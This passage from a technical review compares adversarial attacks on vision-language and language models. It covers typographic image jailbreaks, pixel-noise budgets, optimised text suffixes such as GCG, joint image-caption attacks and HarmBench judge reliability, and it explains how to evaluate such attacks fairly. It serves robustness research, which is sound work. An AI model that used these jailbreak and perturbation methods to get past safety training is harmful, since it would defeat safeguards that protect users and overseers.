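Attack success rose quickly as the text became legible and then levelled off, so font size works more like a threshold than a perturbation budget. Pixel distances don't apply because the whole image is the attack, with no original to compare it with.

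This comparison isolates the effect of the input's form unusually well, because the wording and the judge stay the same. But it may favour typed text, since researchers had developed the prompts as text attacks. About a quarter of the prompts came from an automated search for effective strings, and their success rate on GPT-4o fell from 76.4% as text to 4.9% as pictures. An attack designed for pictures might narrow the gap.

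Balakrishnan and colleagues also degraded the pictures. Rotating them by 30 degrees halved the success rate on Mistral, from 74.5% to 37.7%, but made no difference on GPT-4o. The rate on Claude fell by more than half, from 18.0% to 8.3%, although they describe Claude as less affected than Mistral, which is true in percentage points. Heavy blur reduced success on all four models. Small differences in these results mean little, because the success rate on Qwen3-VL for the same undegraded pictures was 48.2% in one set of results and 43.4% in another.

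### Natural adversarial images

A natural adversarial image is an ordinary-looking picture that a model gets wrong without added noise. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 such photographs. It includes only pictures that ResNet-50 classifiers mislabelled while giving the correct label a low probability. People label about 90% of them correctly.

The nearest equivalent of a budget here is the number of pictures the attacker can search through. An attacker who can search a million photographs for one failure has a much stronger attack than one who can search only ten, even if the pictures they choose look equally ordinary.

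Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 vision-language models on ImageNet-A, RTA-100 (1,000 photographs of objects with misleading written labels), and generated pictures of animals. They made the animal pictures by searching for descriptions, such as dogs stretching on a foggy day, that led an image generator to produce misleading images.

Six of the models were robust versions of CLIP, four of them made with FARE, which fine-tunes CLIP's encoder against pixel attacks. They scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, below standard CLIP on both, although both groups did similarly well on ordinary ImageNet photographs. In Malik and colleagues' tests with pixel attacks, robust versions did better than standard CLIP, so which encoder is better depends on the kind of attack.

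*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* attributes this to fine-tuning on synthetic noise, which does not carry over to natural variation. That is plausible, but FARE also fine-tunes on ImageNet, so good results on ordinary ImageNet photographs could hide a general loss of accuracy on other images. The main results also compare six robust models with three standard ones from OpenAI, and differences in model size may explain part of the gap.

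### Why pixel distances track visibility poorly

ℓp distance is the general name for the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞. If these distances at least measured how visible a change is, we could set the budget for every edited image by visibility. Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, give a counterexample with two photographs, one of a koala and one of an alp. Both perturbations have an ℓ∞ distance of 16 levels. The change to the alp is easy to see and the change to the koala is not, yet the alp's change has the smaller ℓ2 distance.

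On a 224 by 224 image, changing every value by 16 levels gives an ℓ2 distance of 24.3. Changing only half of them by the same amount gives 17.2, with the same ℓ∞ distance. Neither distance depends on what the picture shows, but people notice noise more easily on a smooth surface like a clear sky than on a textured one like fur. This probably explains the difference between the two photographs.

Distances can also be huge when an image looks unchanged. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift. In an extreme case, if a picture consists of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel inverts every pixel. The ℓ2 distance is 388, the largest possible for an image of that size, but nobody would notice the change. The same paper points out that a small edit can matter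 a great deal to a person if it removes an important edge.

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) states that a small ℓp distance may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used ℓp distances. Half of those 27 used them because earlier papers had, and another fifth assumed without giving evidence that they match human perception well.

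### Calibrating attacks against trained models

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tried to compare different kinds of change without measuring visibility. They measured an attack's strength by how well a model can withstand it after training on that same attack. For each of eight attacks, including ordinary pixel noise, warping, and simulated fog and snow, they adversarially trained classifiers over a range of attack sizes and recorded the best accuracy that any of them achieved.

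A new model's score is its accuracy under an attack divided by the accuracy of the best trained classifiers under the same attack, times 100. Suppose a model keeps 30% accuracy under both snow and warping. If the best trained classifiers reach 60% under snow and 40% under warping, the model scores 50 for snow and 75 for warping. The same accuracy gives a higher score for warping because warping is harder to resist.

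The real score adds up accuracy over six sizes of each attack before dividing. Kang and colleagues chose the sizes so that the best accuracies for each attack were close to those for ℓ∞ noise. This was necessary because the attacks' budgets are on very different scales. The budgets they used for training ranged from 2 for warping to 612,000 for pixel noise with a limit on the total change.

The table gives some of their results on 100 ImageNet classes. Training budgets use the 0 to 255 scale, and the last column gives the average score across six attacks that the models were not trained on.

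| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Score against ℓ∞ noise | Score against unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ noise, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ noise, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ2 noise, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training on some ℓ∞ noise also helps against other attacks. But raising the training budget from 4 to 16 improves the ℓ∞ score by 17 points and lowers the average for unseen attacks by almost five, so someone who tested only with ℓ∞ noise would choose the model that does worse against unseen attacks.

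This method is the most rigorous attempt at a common scale, but it measures how hard an attack is to train against, not how large the change looks. A garish patch that a classifier easily learns to ignore would count as weak. The scale also depends on the network and on how well the training went. If training against snow had gone badly, the best accuracy would be too low and every other model's snow score would be too high.

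Extending Kang and colleagues' approach to vision-language models would be difficult. They trained 48 classifiers for eight attacks, which would be very expensive with models of several billion parameters. Training against misleading words in images might also teach a model to ignore writing, which would make it useless for reading signs and documents. ImageNet-A can't be calibrated in the same way because its images have no adjustable distortion size.

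A later version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, drops this calibration. It uses eight attacks at three preset levels and reports average accuracy at the medium level, where a human study checked that the images kept their meaning. Each attack uses PGD to optimise its own parameters, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, so the attacks at least share a search method.

The ranking of models still changes with the attack. A ResNet-50 trained on ℓ∞ noise has 38.9% accuracy against ℓ∞ noise and averages 10.0% across the eight attacks. The same network trained on ℓ2 noise does worse against ℓ∞ noise, at 34.1%, but better on average, at 13.9%. These averages use a single level for each attack, so they depend on how the researchers set it. In the earlier version, a classifier trained on ℓ2 noise seemed to resist warping at small sizes but failed at larger ones, which is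 why Kang and colleagues used six sizes.

### Perceptual distances

Another option is to replace ℓp with a formula designed to match human vision. In *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, Hameed and György (2021) limited their attack by structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of image quality. The attack fooled adversarially trained classifiers on digits and small photographs, and its images looked better than those from an existing attack with a similar success rate. This shows that SSIM can improve pixel attacks, but it doesn't show that SSIM can be used to compare the size of pixel noise with that of a change such as adding a sticky note.

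*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* tests several measures against human judgements, including ℓp, SSIM and distances based on a neural network's features. It cautions against using any of them to define a small change.

An attacker can also fool distances based on network features. The best known, LPIPS, passes both images through a network and compares the resulting features. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) started with a reference image and two altered versions, using cases where people and the metrics agreed on which version was closer to the reference. Changes too faint for people to see often reversed the metrics' ranking. *R-LPIPS* (2023) explains that such metrics inherit the sensitivity of the networks they use. This is a serious problem when LPIPS sets the attack's budget, because the optimiser may find images that LPIPS scores as close to the original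 but a person would not.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tried a related measure for pictures of text, the distance between the embedding of the picture and the embedding of the same words typed out. Across font sizes, shorter distances were associated with higher success rates (correlations between −0.71 and −0.93). But distance did not predict the effect of some degradations. With one of their two embedding models, moderate blur moved the picture slightly further from the text than a 30 degree rotation did, yet Mistral complied with 73.5% of the blurred requests and only 37.7% of the rotated ones.

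### Human judgement

Asking people whether a change is noticeable avoids the errors of a formula, but their answers depend on whether they compare the image with the original or judge it alone. Anyone can see the difference between a clock and the same clock with a note that reads "taxi" when the two are side by side, while most people would miss noise of 8/255. But the photograph with the note may look normal on its own. Wang and colleagues make this point about systems that screen uploaded images. They cite an estimate that half the images in one large web dataset contain text, so a system can't reject every picture with words, but it might treat them as suspicious if the same word kept appearing.

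Visibility also varies within each kind of attack. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) describes the multicoloured noise from ordinary ℓp attacks as often very obvious, and also finds colour-shifting attacks easy to notice.

Checking whether a person still gives the right answer is the only test that works for all five kinds of change, including a noisy photograph, a patch, a note and an unedited picture from ImageNet-A. It can rule out attacks that have changed what the picture shows, but it cannot rank the rest by size, because people would answer correctly for both a clock with invisible noise and a clock with a large note beside it.

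An evaluator can still compare how two models respond to the same attack, or plot one model's accuracy as an attack gets stronger, measured in that attack's own unit. But if a model's accuracy is 40% under pixel noise and 60% with sticky notes, the gap depends as much on the chosen noise budget and note size as on the model, and a larger note or fainter noise could reverse the order.

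## Comparing image attacks with text attacks

A user who wants to mislead a vision-language model can change the typed prompt as well as the image. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods. Image attacks succeeded every time, while the best text attack succeeded only 8% of the time on a chat model trained to avoid toxic replies. The gap was due partly to the models and partly to the poor search methods that text attacks used at the time.

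### Why text is harder to search

An attacker can change a pixel value by as little as one level out of 255, and the gradient usually predicts the effect of such a small change on the loss well. Changes to text cannot be that small, because a language model converts each token into an embedding, and an attacker who types text can only replace one embedding in the model's vocabulary with another.

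Suppose, for simplicity, that each token's embedding is a single number. The current token is at 0, the nearest alternative is at 1, and the loss at 0 is 3 and falls by 2 per unit. A gradient step to 0.1 would lower the loss to about 2.8, but there is no token at 0.1, and rounding to the nearest token leads back to 0. Jumping to 1 would lower the loss to 1 if the slope stayed the same, but the slope may change over that distance, and the actual loss at 1 could be 4.

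An attacker can instead try every replacement token and measure the loss for each. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tried all 50,000 or so tokens at one position, kept the best, and moved on to the next position. Covering 12 positions takes about 600,000 forward passes. Fort's attack on the continuous embeddings took 300 gradient steps.

Some token sequences are also impossible to type. If an attack picks the tokens "note" and "book", typing them together gives "notebook", which the model's software may convert into one different token. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) introduces a toolbox for testing language models that checks for this across the whole conversation, including the joins between the attacker's text and the text around it. In 3,000 attack runs, this check caught 2% more impossible sequences than earlier tools, and the problem affected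 94% of the runs. Evaluators should therefore convert the result to ordinary text and test it again, just as they should retest an image attack after rounding.

### Nothing plays the part of ε

A limit on the number of changed letters or words does little to limit the change in meaning. Changing one letter turns "The drug is now safe" into "The drug is not safe". "This medicine no longer poses any danger" shares no words with the first sentence but means nearly the same.

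Researchers who attack text classifiers combine several constraints instead. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) sorts them into four kinds: the new text should keep the meaning, add no grammatical errors, stay close to the original spelling, and not look suspicious. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives an example of suspicious text, an academic paper in which a Shakespearean synonym replaces a modern word.

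Checking whether a text attack preserves meaning takes human raters, and their answers can depend on how the question is worded. Many studies ask whether two texts are similar, but people may say yes to sentences that differ by only a few words even if the meaning has changed. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* recommends asking directly whether the change preserves the meaning.

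Jailbreaks usually have none of these constraints. Users who attack through their own messages have nothing to hide, so they can add a string of nonsense. The *AdversariaLLM* toolbox therefore tracks queries, time and computation instead of distance. *Position* (2025), a critique of recent research on attacking language models, argues that these attacks raise problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than earlier ones, and notes that researchers often place no limit on the attacker.

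An image budget of 8/255 and a text budget of 20 tokens are different kinds of limit. The first restricts how far the attacker can move the input from an original image, while the second restricts how many tokens the attacker can add, regardless of their content.

### Counting the choices

Images and text can be compared by counting the attacker's options in bits, where n options equal log₂ n bits. Under a budget of 4/255, each value in an image can take nine levels: the original, four above and four below. That is 3.17 bits per value, ignoring values close to black or white, so an image of 150,528 values offers about 477,000 bits. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 offer about 300 bits. An attacker would need nearly 32,000 tokens to match the image.

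However, this counts the inputs an attacker could send rather than the outputs they could cause, and almost every pattern of faint noise leaves the model's answer unchanged. Choosing one label out of 1,000 takes only ten bits, so hundreds of thousands of bits are far more than an attacker needs, provided they can find a pattern that works.

The bit count is also a poor measure of attack strength. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 increases the bits per value by 59%, from 3.17 to 5.04. Over the same range, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o more than tripled.

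### Measuring usable control

Fort tried to measure how many bits of input it takes to control one bit of output. The experiments used small language models, with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and no images. The attack could add a perturbation of any size to the embeddings of the first few tokens, and it succeeded if the model then produced an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens. Fort recorded the sequence length at which the attack succeeded half the time.

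In Pythia-70M, the smallest model in a family of open language models, an embedding has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. An attacker who controlled one embedding could force about 24 output tokens. Each output token carries 15.6 bits, so the attacker controlled about 378 bits of output, or one for every 21.7 bits of input. The ratio of input bits to output bits was between 15 and 25 for all five Pythia models. Fort calls it remarkably constant, but it was 49 for Phi-1, a Microsoft model.

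Replacing tokens in Pythia-70M took about eight attack tokens per output token, or about eight bits of input per bit of output. Per token, this attack was about 0.5% as strong as the attack on embeddings. Fort's theory, that an attack's strength depends on the size of the space the attacker controls, predicted 0.2%. Per bit, the token attack was 2.6 times more efficient than the embedding attack.

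That is a reasonable match for such a simple theory, but the exact numbers depend on uncertain assumptions. Fort acknowledges that the models may not use all 16 bits of each number. If they used only six, the figure for embeddings would fall from 21.7 to about 8, the same as for tokens. The token search also went through each position only once, so a better search might have needed fewer tokens.

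Fort left size-limited perturbations for future work, so these results do not show how many words the 477,000 bits of an image could control. They suggest that 20 attack tokens could force only two or three exact output tokens. That may still be enough for a jailbreak, because Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins its reply with harmful text tends to continue by itself.

### An 8% success rate against 100%

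Carlini and colleagues tried to make chat models produce toxic phrases of one to three tokens during ordinary conversations. They counted a reply as a success if it contained the phrase anywhere, even if the model immediately took it back, as happened in a few cases.

The text attacks used two existing optimisers, ARCA and GBDA, each of which could change up to 30 tokens. The table gives the success rates for attack text placed before and after the user's question.

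| Model | ARCA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Vicuna is a version of LLaMA further trained for chat and, according to Carlini and colleagues, to prevent toxic output. This training seems to have helped a great deal against attack text placed after the question. When the text came before the question, ARCA did slightly better on Vicuna than on LLaMA.

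For images, they ran PGD for up to 500 steps on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4, and it succeeded in every case. Mini GPT-4 allows the closest comparison with the text attacks because it connects an image encoder to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. Largely the same language model therefore resisted at least 92% of the text attacks but none of the image attacks.

The limits on the two attacks were not comparable, though. The text attacks were limited to 30 tokens, while the image attack had an arbitrarily large ε and started from random noise instead of a photograph. The image attack had no picture to preserve, so its 100% success rate cannot be compared with one for photographs at ε = 8/255.

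In practice, the image attack used little of this freedom. The average ℓ2 distance from the starting noise was 0.86 for LLaVA and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. On a 224 by 224 image with values from 0 to 1, those distances would change a typical value by about 0.6 and 2.6 levels. A strict budget might therefore have made little difference on these models, although 0.6 of a level is so small that rounding to 8 bits could undo some of the attacks. (Carlini and colleagues describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others. Their distances differ by factors of about 3 to 4.5.)

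### Testing the text attacks on problems with a known answer

The low success rates on Vicuna could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the text attacks were weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues tried the attacks on test cases they had built to have a known solution, as Zimmermann and colleagues had done for image classifiers.

The researchers used GPT-2 and looked for phrases that almost always lead to the same next word, as "Barack" leads to "Obama". They then put up to a million short texts in front of each phrase until one produced a rare next word. The attack had to find any text of the same length, between 2 and 20 tokens, that produced the same rare word. Only about one text in a million works, so with two tokens and a vocabulary of about 50,000, there are some 2,500 correct answers among 2.5 billion possibilities.

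ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens as the problem required, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA solved 9.5%. Brute force solved all of them because Carlini and colleagues built each problem from an answer that brute force had already found.

ARCA's 8% on Vicuna is therefore weak evidence that Vicuna resists text attacks. We still can't say how much of the gap between text and image attacks came from poor search, because the planted problems used a different model and harmless target words.

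Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text optimiser could make aligned models produce harmful output. They based this partly on the planted problems and partly on the image attacks, which prove that some input vectors make these language models write toxic text. The image evidence is less conclusive because an image can produce vectors that don't correspond to any token. Fort, by contrast, argues that tokenisation is in some sense a very powerful defence because it leaves the attacker so few options.

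### What stronger text attacks have shown since

The conjecture has held up well. Fort cites later work from 2023 in which Zou and colleagues optimised short pieces of text that jailbroke language models. Optimised text also worked for Gupta and colleagues, who used suffixes, and for Balakrishnan and colleagues, whose test included automatically found prompts.

Fixing software errors has also made text attacks more successful. *AdversariaLLM* corrected how its code splits text into tokens and marks the end of a turn. On some models, this raised an existing attack's success rate by up to 28%, with the same algorithm, requests and model weights. A comparison between text and image attacks can therefore depend on which implementation of the text attack the evaluator uses, and the 8% from 2023 doesn't show how well text attacks work now.

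### Changing the image and the text together

An attacker who controls both inputs can alter the image and the text together. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, tested such combined attacks on CLIP and on two related models, ALBEF and TCL, which add another encoder to merge the image and text features.

Their budget allowed an ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255 to the image and the replacement of one caption word with one of ten candidates. These limits are separate, with no defined conversion between them. On a 224 by 224 image, the 2/255 limit allows about 350,000 bits of choice, while replacing one word in a 12-word caption allows about seven.

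The main task was to find the right caption for a photograph. On one version of CLIP, replacing a word made the model's first choice wrong in 19.6% of cases, changing the image did so in 56.2%, and making both changes separately did so in 64.0%. The text attack used seven bits and succeeded about a third as often as the image attack, which used 350,000. The combined rate is close to the 64.8% expected if the two attacks succeed or fail independently, since both would then fail in 35.2% of cases (80.4% × 43.8%).

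Separate changes to the image and the text can cancel each other out, which Zhang and colleagues call a "1+1<1" effect. In their example, altering the image made ALBEF answer incorrectly when asked whether a sentence followed from the image, but altering the sentence as well restored the correct answer.

Their own method, Co-Attack, coordinates the changes to the image and the text. It replaces the word first, because text is harder to optimise, and then runs PGD on the image with the new caption fixed. For CLIP, the loss pushes the image's embedding away from the embeddings of both the original image and the altered caption. This raised the success rate from 64.0% to 73.8%.

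The benefit of attacking the text as well as the image depends on the task. When ALBEF was used to classify whether a sentence followed from a picture, PGD on the image alone succeeded 77.3% of the time. Changing both inputs separately succeeded only 70.6% of the time, despite Zhang and colleagues' general conclusion that two changes are stronger than one. Co-Attack reached 79.3%, only two points better than PGD on the image alone. A report on a joint attack therefore needs an image-only result with the same loss and number of steps.

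### Transfer reverses the order

Later joint attacks alternate between changing the image and changing the text. *VLATTACK* (2023) searches for image-text pairs in this way. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SADCA, which alternates five times between replacing a word and taking ten steps on the image. SADCA also moves the image towards captions of other photographs, and the caption towards other photographs. Its budget is 8/255 for the image and one word for the text.

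The table shows how often each attack prevented a model from choosing the right caption. The first two results columns are for the model the attacker used for the optimisation. The others are averages over three models the attacker did not use.

| Model used for the attack | Same model: image only | Same model: text only | Other models: image only | Other models: text only | Other models: Co-Attack | Other models: SADCA |
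|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 93.7% | 11.6% | 16.3% | 24.9% | 33.5% | 88.4% |
| TCL | 99.4% | 14.5% | 20.3% | 25.0% | 38.2% | 88.1% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 69.3% | 28.3% | 6.9% | 17.3% | 16.0% | 90.7% |
| CLIP (convolutional) | 89.8% | 30.4% | 4.1% | 16.4% | 16.8% | 60.7% |

The image attack succeeds two to eight times as often as the text attack on the model used for the optimisation, but the text attack succeeds more often in every row for other models. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) had already reported a similar pattern. When ALBEF was the source model, altered images fooled TCL 4.6% of the time and altered captions fooled it 9.4% of the time. Which attack looks stronger therefore depends on whether the attacker has the target model's weights.

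One likely reason is that replacing a word often changes what the caption means. Word changes optimised on ALBEF fooled the transformer version of CLIP 29.3% of the time, compared with 28.3% for changes optimised on that version of CLIP itself. Optimising on the target model gave no advantage, so the changes probably don't exploit a weakness specific to CLIP. If "dog" becomes "wolf", the caption no longer fits the photograph, and a model that ranks it lower is correct. Testing random replacements from the same candidate list, and having people rate the altered captions, would show how many of the successes are real errors.

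SADCA has a large lead over the best earlier attack, but with ALBEF as the source, about three quarters of that lead was available without SADCA's new method of coordinating image and text. The earlier attack reached 69.7% on other models with its original settings. When Li and colleagues gave it as many steps as SADCA and added random image transformations, it reached 83.9%.

They also sent the altered images to commercial chat models and asked whether the picture showed what the altered caption described. GPT-5 failed to confirm the match in 79% of cases, compared with 24% for the original pairs. For Claude 4.5 the figures were 79% and 22%, and for Gemini 2.0 they were 52% and 7%. But since the question contains the altered caption, "no" may be the right answer. The comparison doesn't include altered captions with the original photographs, so readers can't tell how much of the effect came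 from the pixels.

### Changing embeddings instead of words

Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, perturb the prompt's embedding within an ℓ2 budget and the image within an ℓ∞ budget. Both inputs are then continuous, so PGD can change them together without a discrete search.

However, ordinary users send text, which the model's own software converts into embeddings. In the example with one number per token, a perturbation might move the prompt from 0 to 0.3. The nearest text a user could type is still the original prompt, which lacks the perturbation. Fang and colleagues say that the ℓ2 budget preserves the prompt's meaning, but an embedding between two tokens corresponds to no text whose meaning a person could check.

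The paper calls the attack black-box and states that the attacker cannot see the model's probabilities. But the attack computes its loss from the probability of the target text and estimates gradients by adding noise to the embeddings, so an attacker would need access to both the probabilities and the embeddings.

Their results also need independent replication. The new attack beats the stronger of two earlier ones by exactly 5.0 percentage points on each of four tasks for LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2, using photographs from MS-COCO, a standard image collection. Twelve separate measurements would be very unlikely to all give the same difference.

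Lin and colleagues use text embeddings in a way that a real attacker could copy. Their search keeps a set of embeddings close in meaning to the name of the pictured object and pushes the image's features away from them. The embeddings only guide the search, and the finished perturbation applies only to the image, so the method belongs with image attacks in any comparison.

Embedding attacks are still useful for stress tests, and the *AdversariaLLM* toolbox lists them separately from attacks on tokens. Every typed prompt is a sequence of embeddings, so a model that resisted every possible embedding sequence of a given length would resist every prompt of that length. A successful embedding attack is much weaker evidence about how the model handles typed prompts, because there may be no text with the same effect.

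Fort describes two ways an outsider might influence the embeddings directly. Some retrieval systems insert documents into the model as vectors, and whoever controls the retrieval could alter those vectors. An outsider could also upload an altered image, since changing the pixels changes the vectors that a model like LLaVA passes to its language model.

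## Setting up a fair comparison

To compare attacks that use pixel noise, words in an image or changes to a prompt, an evaluator has to set most of the rules before running any of them. Someone who chooses the judge or the noise budget after seeing the results can often find a setup in which their own attack does best.

### The goal and the judge

The first step is to set the same goal for every attack. If the pixel attack only has to cause a wrong answer while the text attack has to produce a particular sentence, the pixel attack will probably look stronger for that reason alone. The evaluator also needs a judge, which is the rule, model or person that decides whether a reply meets the goal.

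Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench*, a standard test of jailbreaks. They found that earlier papers used at least nine different evaluation set-ups and rarely compared the same attacks. Nobody had standardised the number of tokens a model generates before the judge reads its reply, and this setting alone changed attack success rates by up to 30%. Many judges at the time searched for refusal phrases, so a short limit could cut off a reply before the model refused. *HarmBench* sets the length at 512 tokens.

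Reply length also affects scores on ordinary questions under a lenient rule like the one Fox and colleagues used, since a longer reply has more chances to include the right word.

Mazeika and colleagues tested judges on three difficult kinds of reply: a refusal followed by compliance, a harmless paragraph on another subject, and a harmful answer to a different request. The table lists each judge's accuracy on these replies and its agreement with human labels on replies from real attacks.

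| Judge | Agreement with people | Refusal, then compliance | Harmless paragraph | Answer to a different request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 69.9% | 45.2% | 28.2% | 35.2% |
| Llama Guard | 66.9% | 50.8% | 99.0% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 with an earlier paper's prompt | 88.4% | 89.0% | 100% | 78.7% |
| HarmBench's own judge | 93.2% | 95.7% | 98.0% | 93.4% |

The phrase search counted about 72% of the harmless paragraphs as successful attacks. This error could favour pixel attacks, because strong noise can make a model write nonsense that contains no refusal.

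HarmBench's judge agrees with human labels most often, but its developers used the same labelled replies to tune the instructions it was trained with, so the 93.2% agreement may be slightly too high. The agreement figures also exclude requests that come with an image, so anyone using this judge for image attacks should label a sample of replies by hand.

An attack that uses a judge during its search needs a different judge for the final score, because the search may exploit the first judge's mistakes. HarmBench supplies a second judge for this. On about 600 labelled replies, the two judges made 41 and 51 errors and shared 26 of them. Mazeika and colleagues consider the judges distinct enough, but if their errors were independent, they would share only three or four. About half of the search judge's errors therefore recur in the final test.

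### What the attacker can see and change

The comparison should next state what access each attack needs to the model and what changes it may make to the input. Attacks that need different access are often tested on different models, which can distort their average results.

One of HarmBench's text attacks, GCG, uses gradients to find a string of tokens to add to a request. Another, TAP-Transfer, reuses prompts that a language model wrote to get past GPT-4's restrictions. GCG has an average success rate of 54.3%, and TAP-Transfer has one of 48.3%. But GCG was tested on 19 models, all open, while TAP-Transfer was tested on 29, including three versions of Claude on which it almost never worked. On the 19 models used to test both attacks, TAP-Transfer averages 53.6%, so most of GCG's lead comes from the choice of models.

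HarmBench also has 110 tasks that pair an image with a request about it, such as a photograph of a lock and a question about how to pick it. It runs four methods on them:

- PGD on the image;
- a patch optimised with PGD;
- the request written into the image;
- the plain request with the original image, which serves as a control.

The targets are InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and GPT-4V, a closed model on which PGD cannot run directly.

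In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues report relatively high success rates for the two PGD attacks and low ones for requests written into the image. However, PGD searches for the best image, while the written attack does no search and always adds the same instruction, to "complete the instruction in the image". Balakrishnan and colleagues found that font size alone made a large difference, so a written attack that searched over sizes and layouts might do much better. HarmBench's result therefore compares these particular implementations, and is weak evidence that pixel noise is generally stronger than writing.

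### Tuning every method equally

Researchers can easily weaken a baseline by accident when they rewrite its code. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn papers on text jailbreaks into working programs. Across 30 attacks, the reproduced success rates averaged only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. But individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above, and the typical gap was nearly six points.

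For five of the attacks, they also compared programs written from the paper alone with programs written using the original code. Access to the code raised the average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%, and one attack's rate by 48.6 points. A new attack that beats a rewritten baseline by 15 points may therefore be no better than the original. Before using a baseline, an evaluator should reproduce its published result on the original target and run the usual checks for a failed attack.

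Each method should get the same number of tuning trials, but the settings can differ, since a step size that suits one attack may be useless for another. If researchers tried 50 combinations of loss, step size and layer for a new attack, PGD should also get 50 trials, including different losses and numbers of restarts.

Tuning trials need examples that are kept out of the final test. HarmBench reserves 100 of its 510 tasks for development and forbids tuning on the other 410, which form the final test. The main comparison in *Jailbreak Foundry* scores attacks consistently, using the same requests and judge for each, but it doesn't equalise the tuning because every attack uses the default settings from its own paper.

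### Recording effort

Since text attacks have no ε, *AdversariaLLM* compares them by effort. Each of its three measures has a weakness:

- The number of queries, which the toolbox defines as forward passes, omits the backward passes that a gradient attack also needs.
- Running time depends on the hardware and the quality of the code.
- The number of arithmetic operations avoids both problems, but outsiders cannot count it exactly on a closed model.

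Attack methods also differ in how much effort goes into finding an attack and how much into using it. With GCG, nearly all the effort goes into the search, and Mazeika and colleagues report that it takes 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with seven billion parameters. With Best-of-N, most of the effort goes into repeated attempts, making small random changes to a request and sampling replies until one succeeds.

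Suppose one attack takes 1,000 passes to prepare and then works on every attempt, while another takes no preparation but needs 50 attempts for each success. At one pass per attempt, the second takes less computation for up to 20 successes, and the first takes less after that. Reporting only a single total would hide this difference. It matters for images too, because an attacker may spend hours optimising one picture and then post it in many places, whereas a handwritten note takes no computation.

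*AdversariaLLM* tests an attack after every step of its search, so one run shows how the success rate rises with the number of steps. It can also report a cumulative rate, which counts a success if any version so far has worked. The cumulative rate is the right figure for an attacker who can keep trying and see the replies, but the final version's success rate is more relevant for someone who has to post a single image and hope it works.

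Retries also count as effort. One attack reproduced in *Jailbreak Foundry* succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 68% in the original paper, and Fang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to stronger retries.

### Testing a range of budgets

Ranking attacks at a single value of ε can be misleading, so each attack should be tested at several perturbation sizes. For pixel noise, that means several values of ε. For a written word, it could mean several font sizes, and for a text attack, several limits on the number of changed words.

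Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues chose their range of ℓ∞ budgets by experiment. At the lower end, 0.002, the replies still resembled the originals under every attack, and at the upper end, 0.005, the differences between attacks became pronounced. It is useful to include the point at which attacks start to work, but a range chosen to bring out differences may also exaggerate them. The usual budget of 8/255 is about six times larger than their maximum, and several of the attacks might succeed almost every time at that budget.

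Their method's lead over the strongest rival also depended on the model. Measured as a relative reduction in ROUGE-L, this lead was up to 97.93% on Qwen2.5-VL, 18.90% on LLaVA-1.5 and 3.07% on Gemma 3. Relative figures can make a small difference look large. For example, the 18.90% reduction on LLaVA-1.5 is a fall from 0.291 to 0.236 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Clean and random controls

An attack's success rate means little without the rate for unaltered inputs. On HarmBench's 200 standard requests, GCG succeeded 90.5% of the time on a model called Zephyr 7B and 90.0% of the time on Vicuna 7B. But Zephyr also complied with 83.0% of the plain requests, compared with 21.5% for Vicuna. GCG therefore added only 7.5 points on Zephyr and 68.5 on Vicuna. (These models date from 2023, so the rates themselves are a poor guide to current ones.)

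An attack can even make a model less likely to comply. On the full set of text tasks, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 33.0% of plain requests, but with only 2.8% of the same requests inside human-written jailbreak templates. The model may have learned to recognise the templates.

Each kind of attack also needs a random control of the same size. For pixel noise, this means adding or subtracting ε at random for every pixel value, then rounding the image and scoring the reply as for the attack. For a handwritten note, the control is the same note with the word hidden, as in *SCAM*. For a text change, the control is a random replacement from the attacker's list of candidates. If the attack gets five restarts, the control should get five random draws, because extra attempts alone can produce many successes, as with Botocan and colleagues' random patches.

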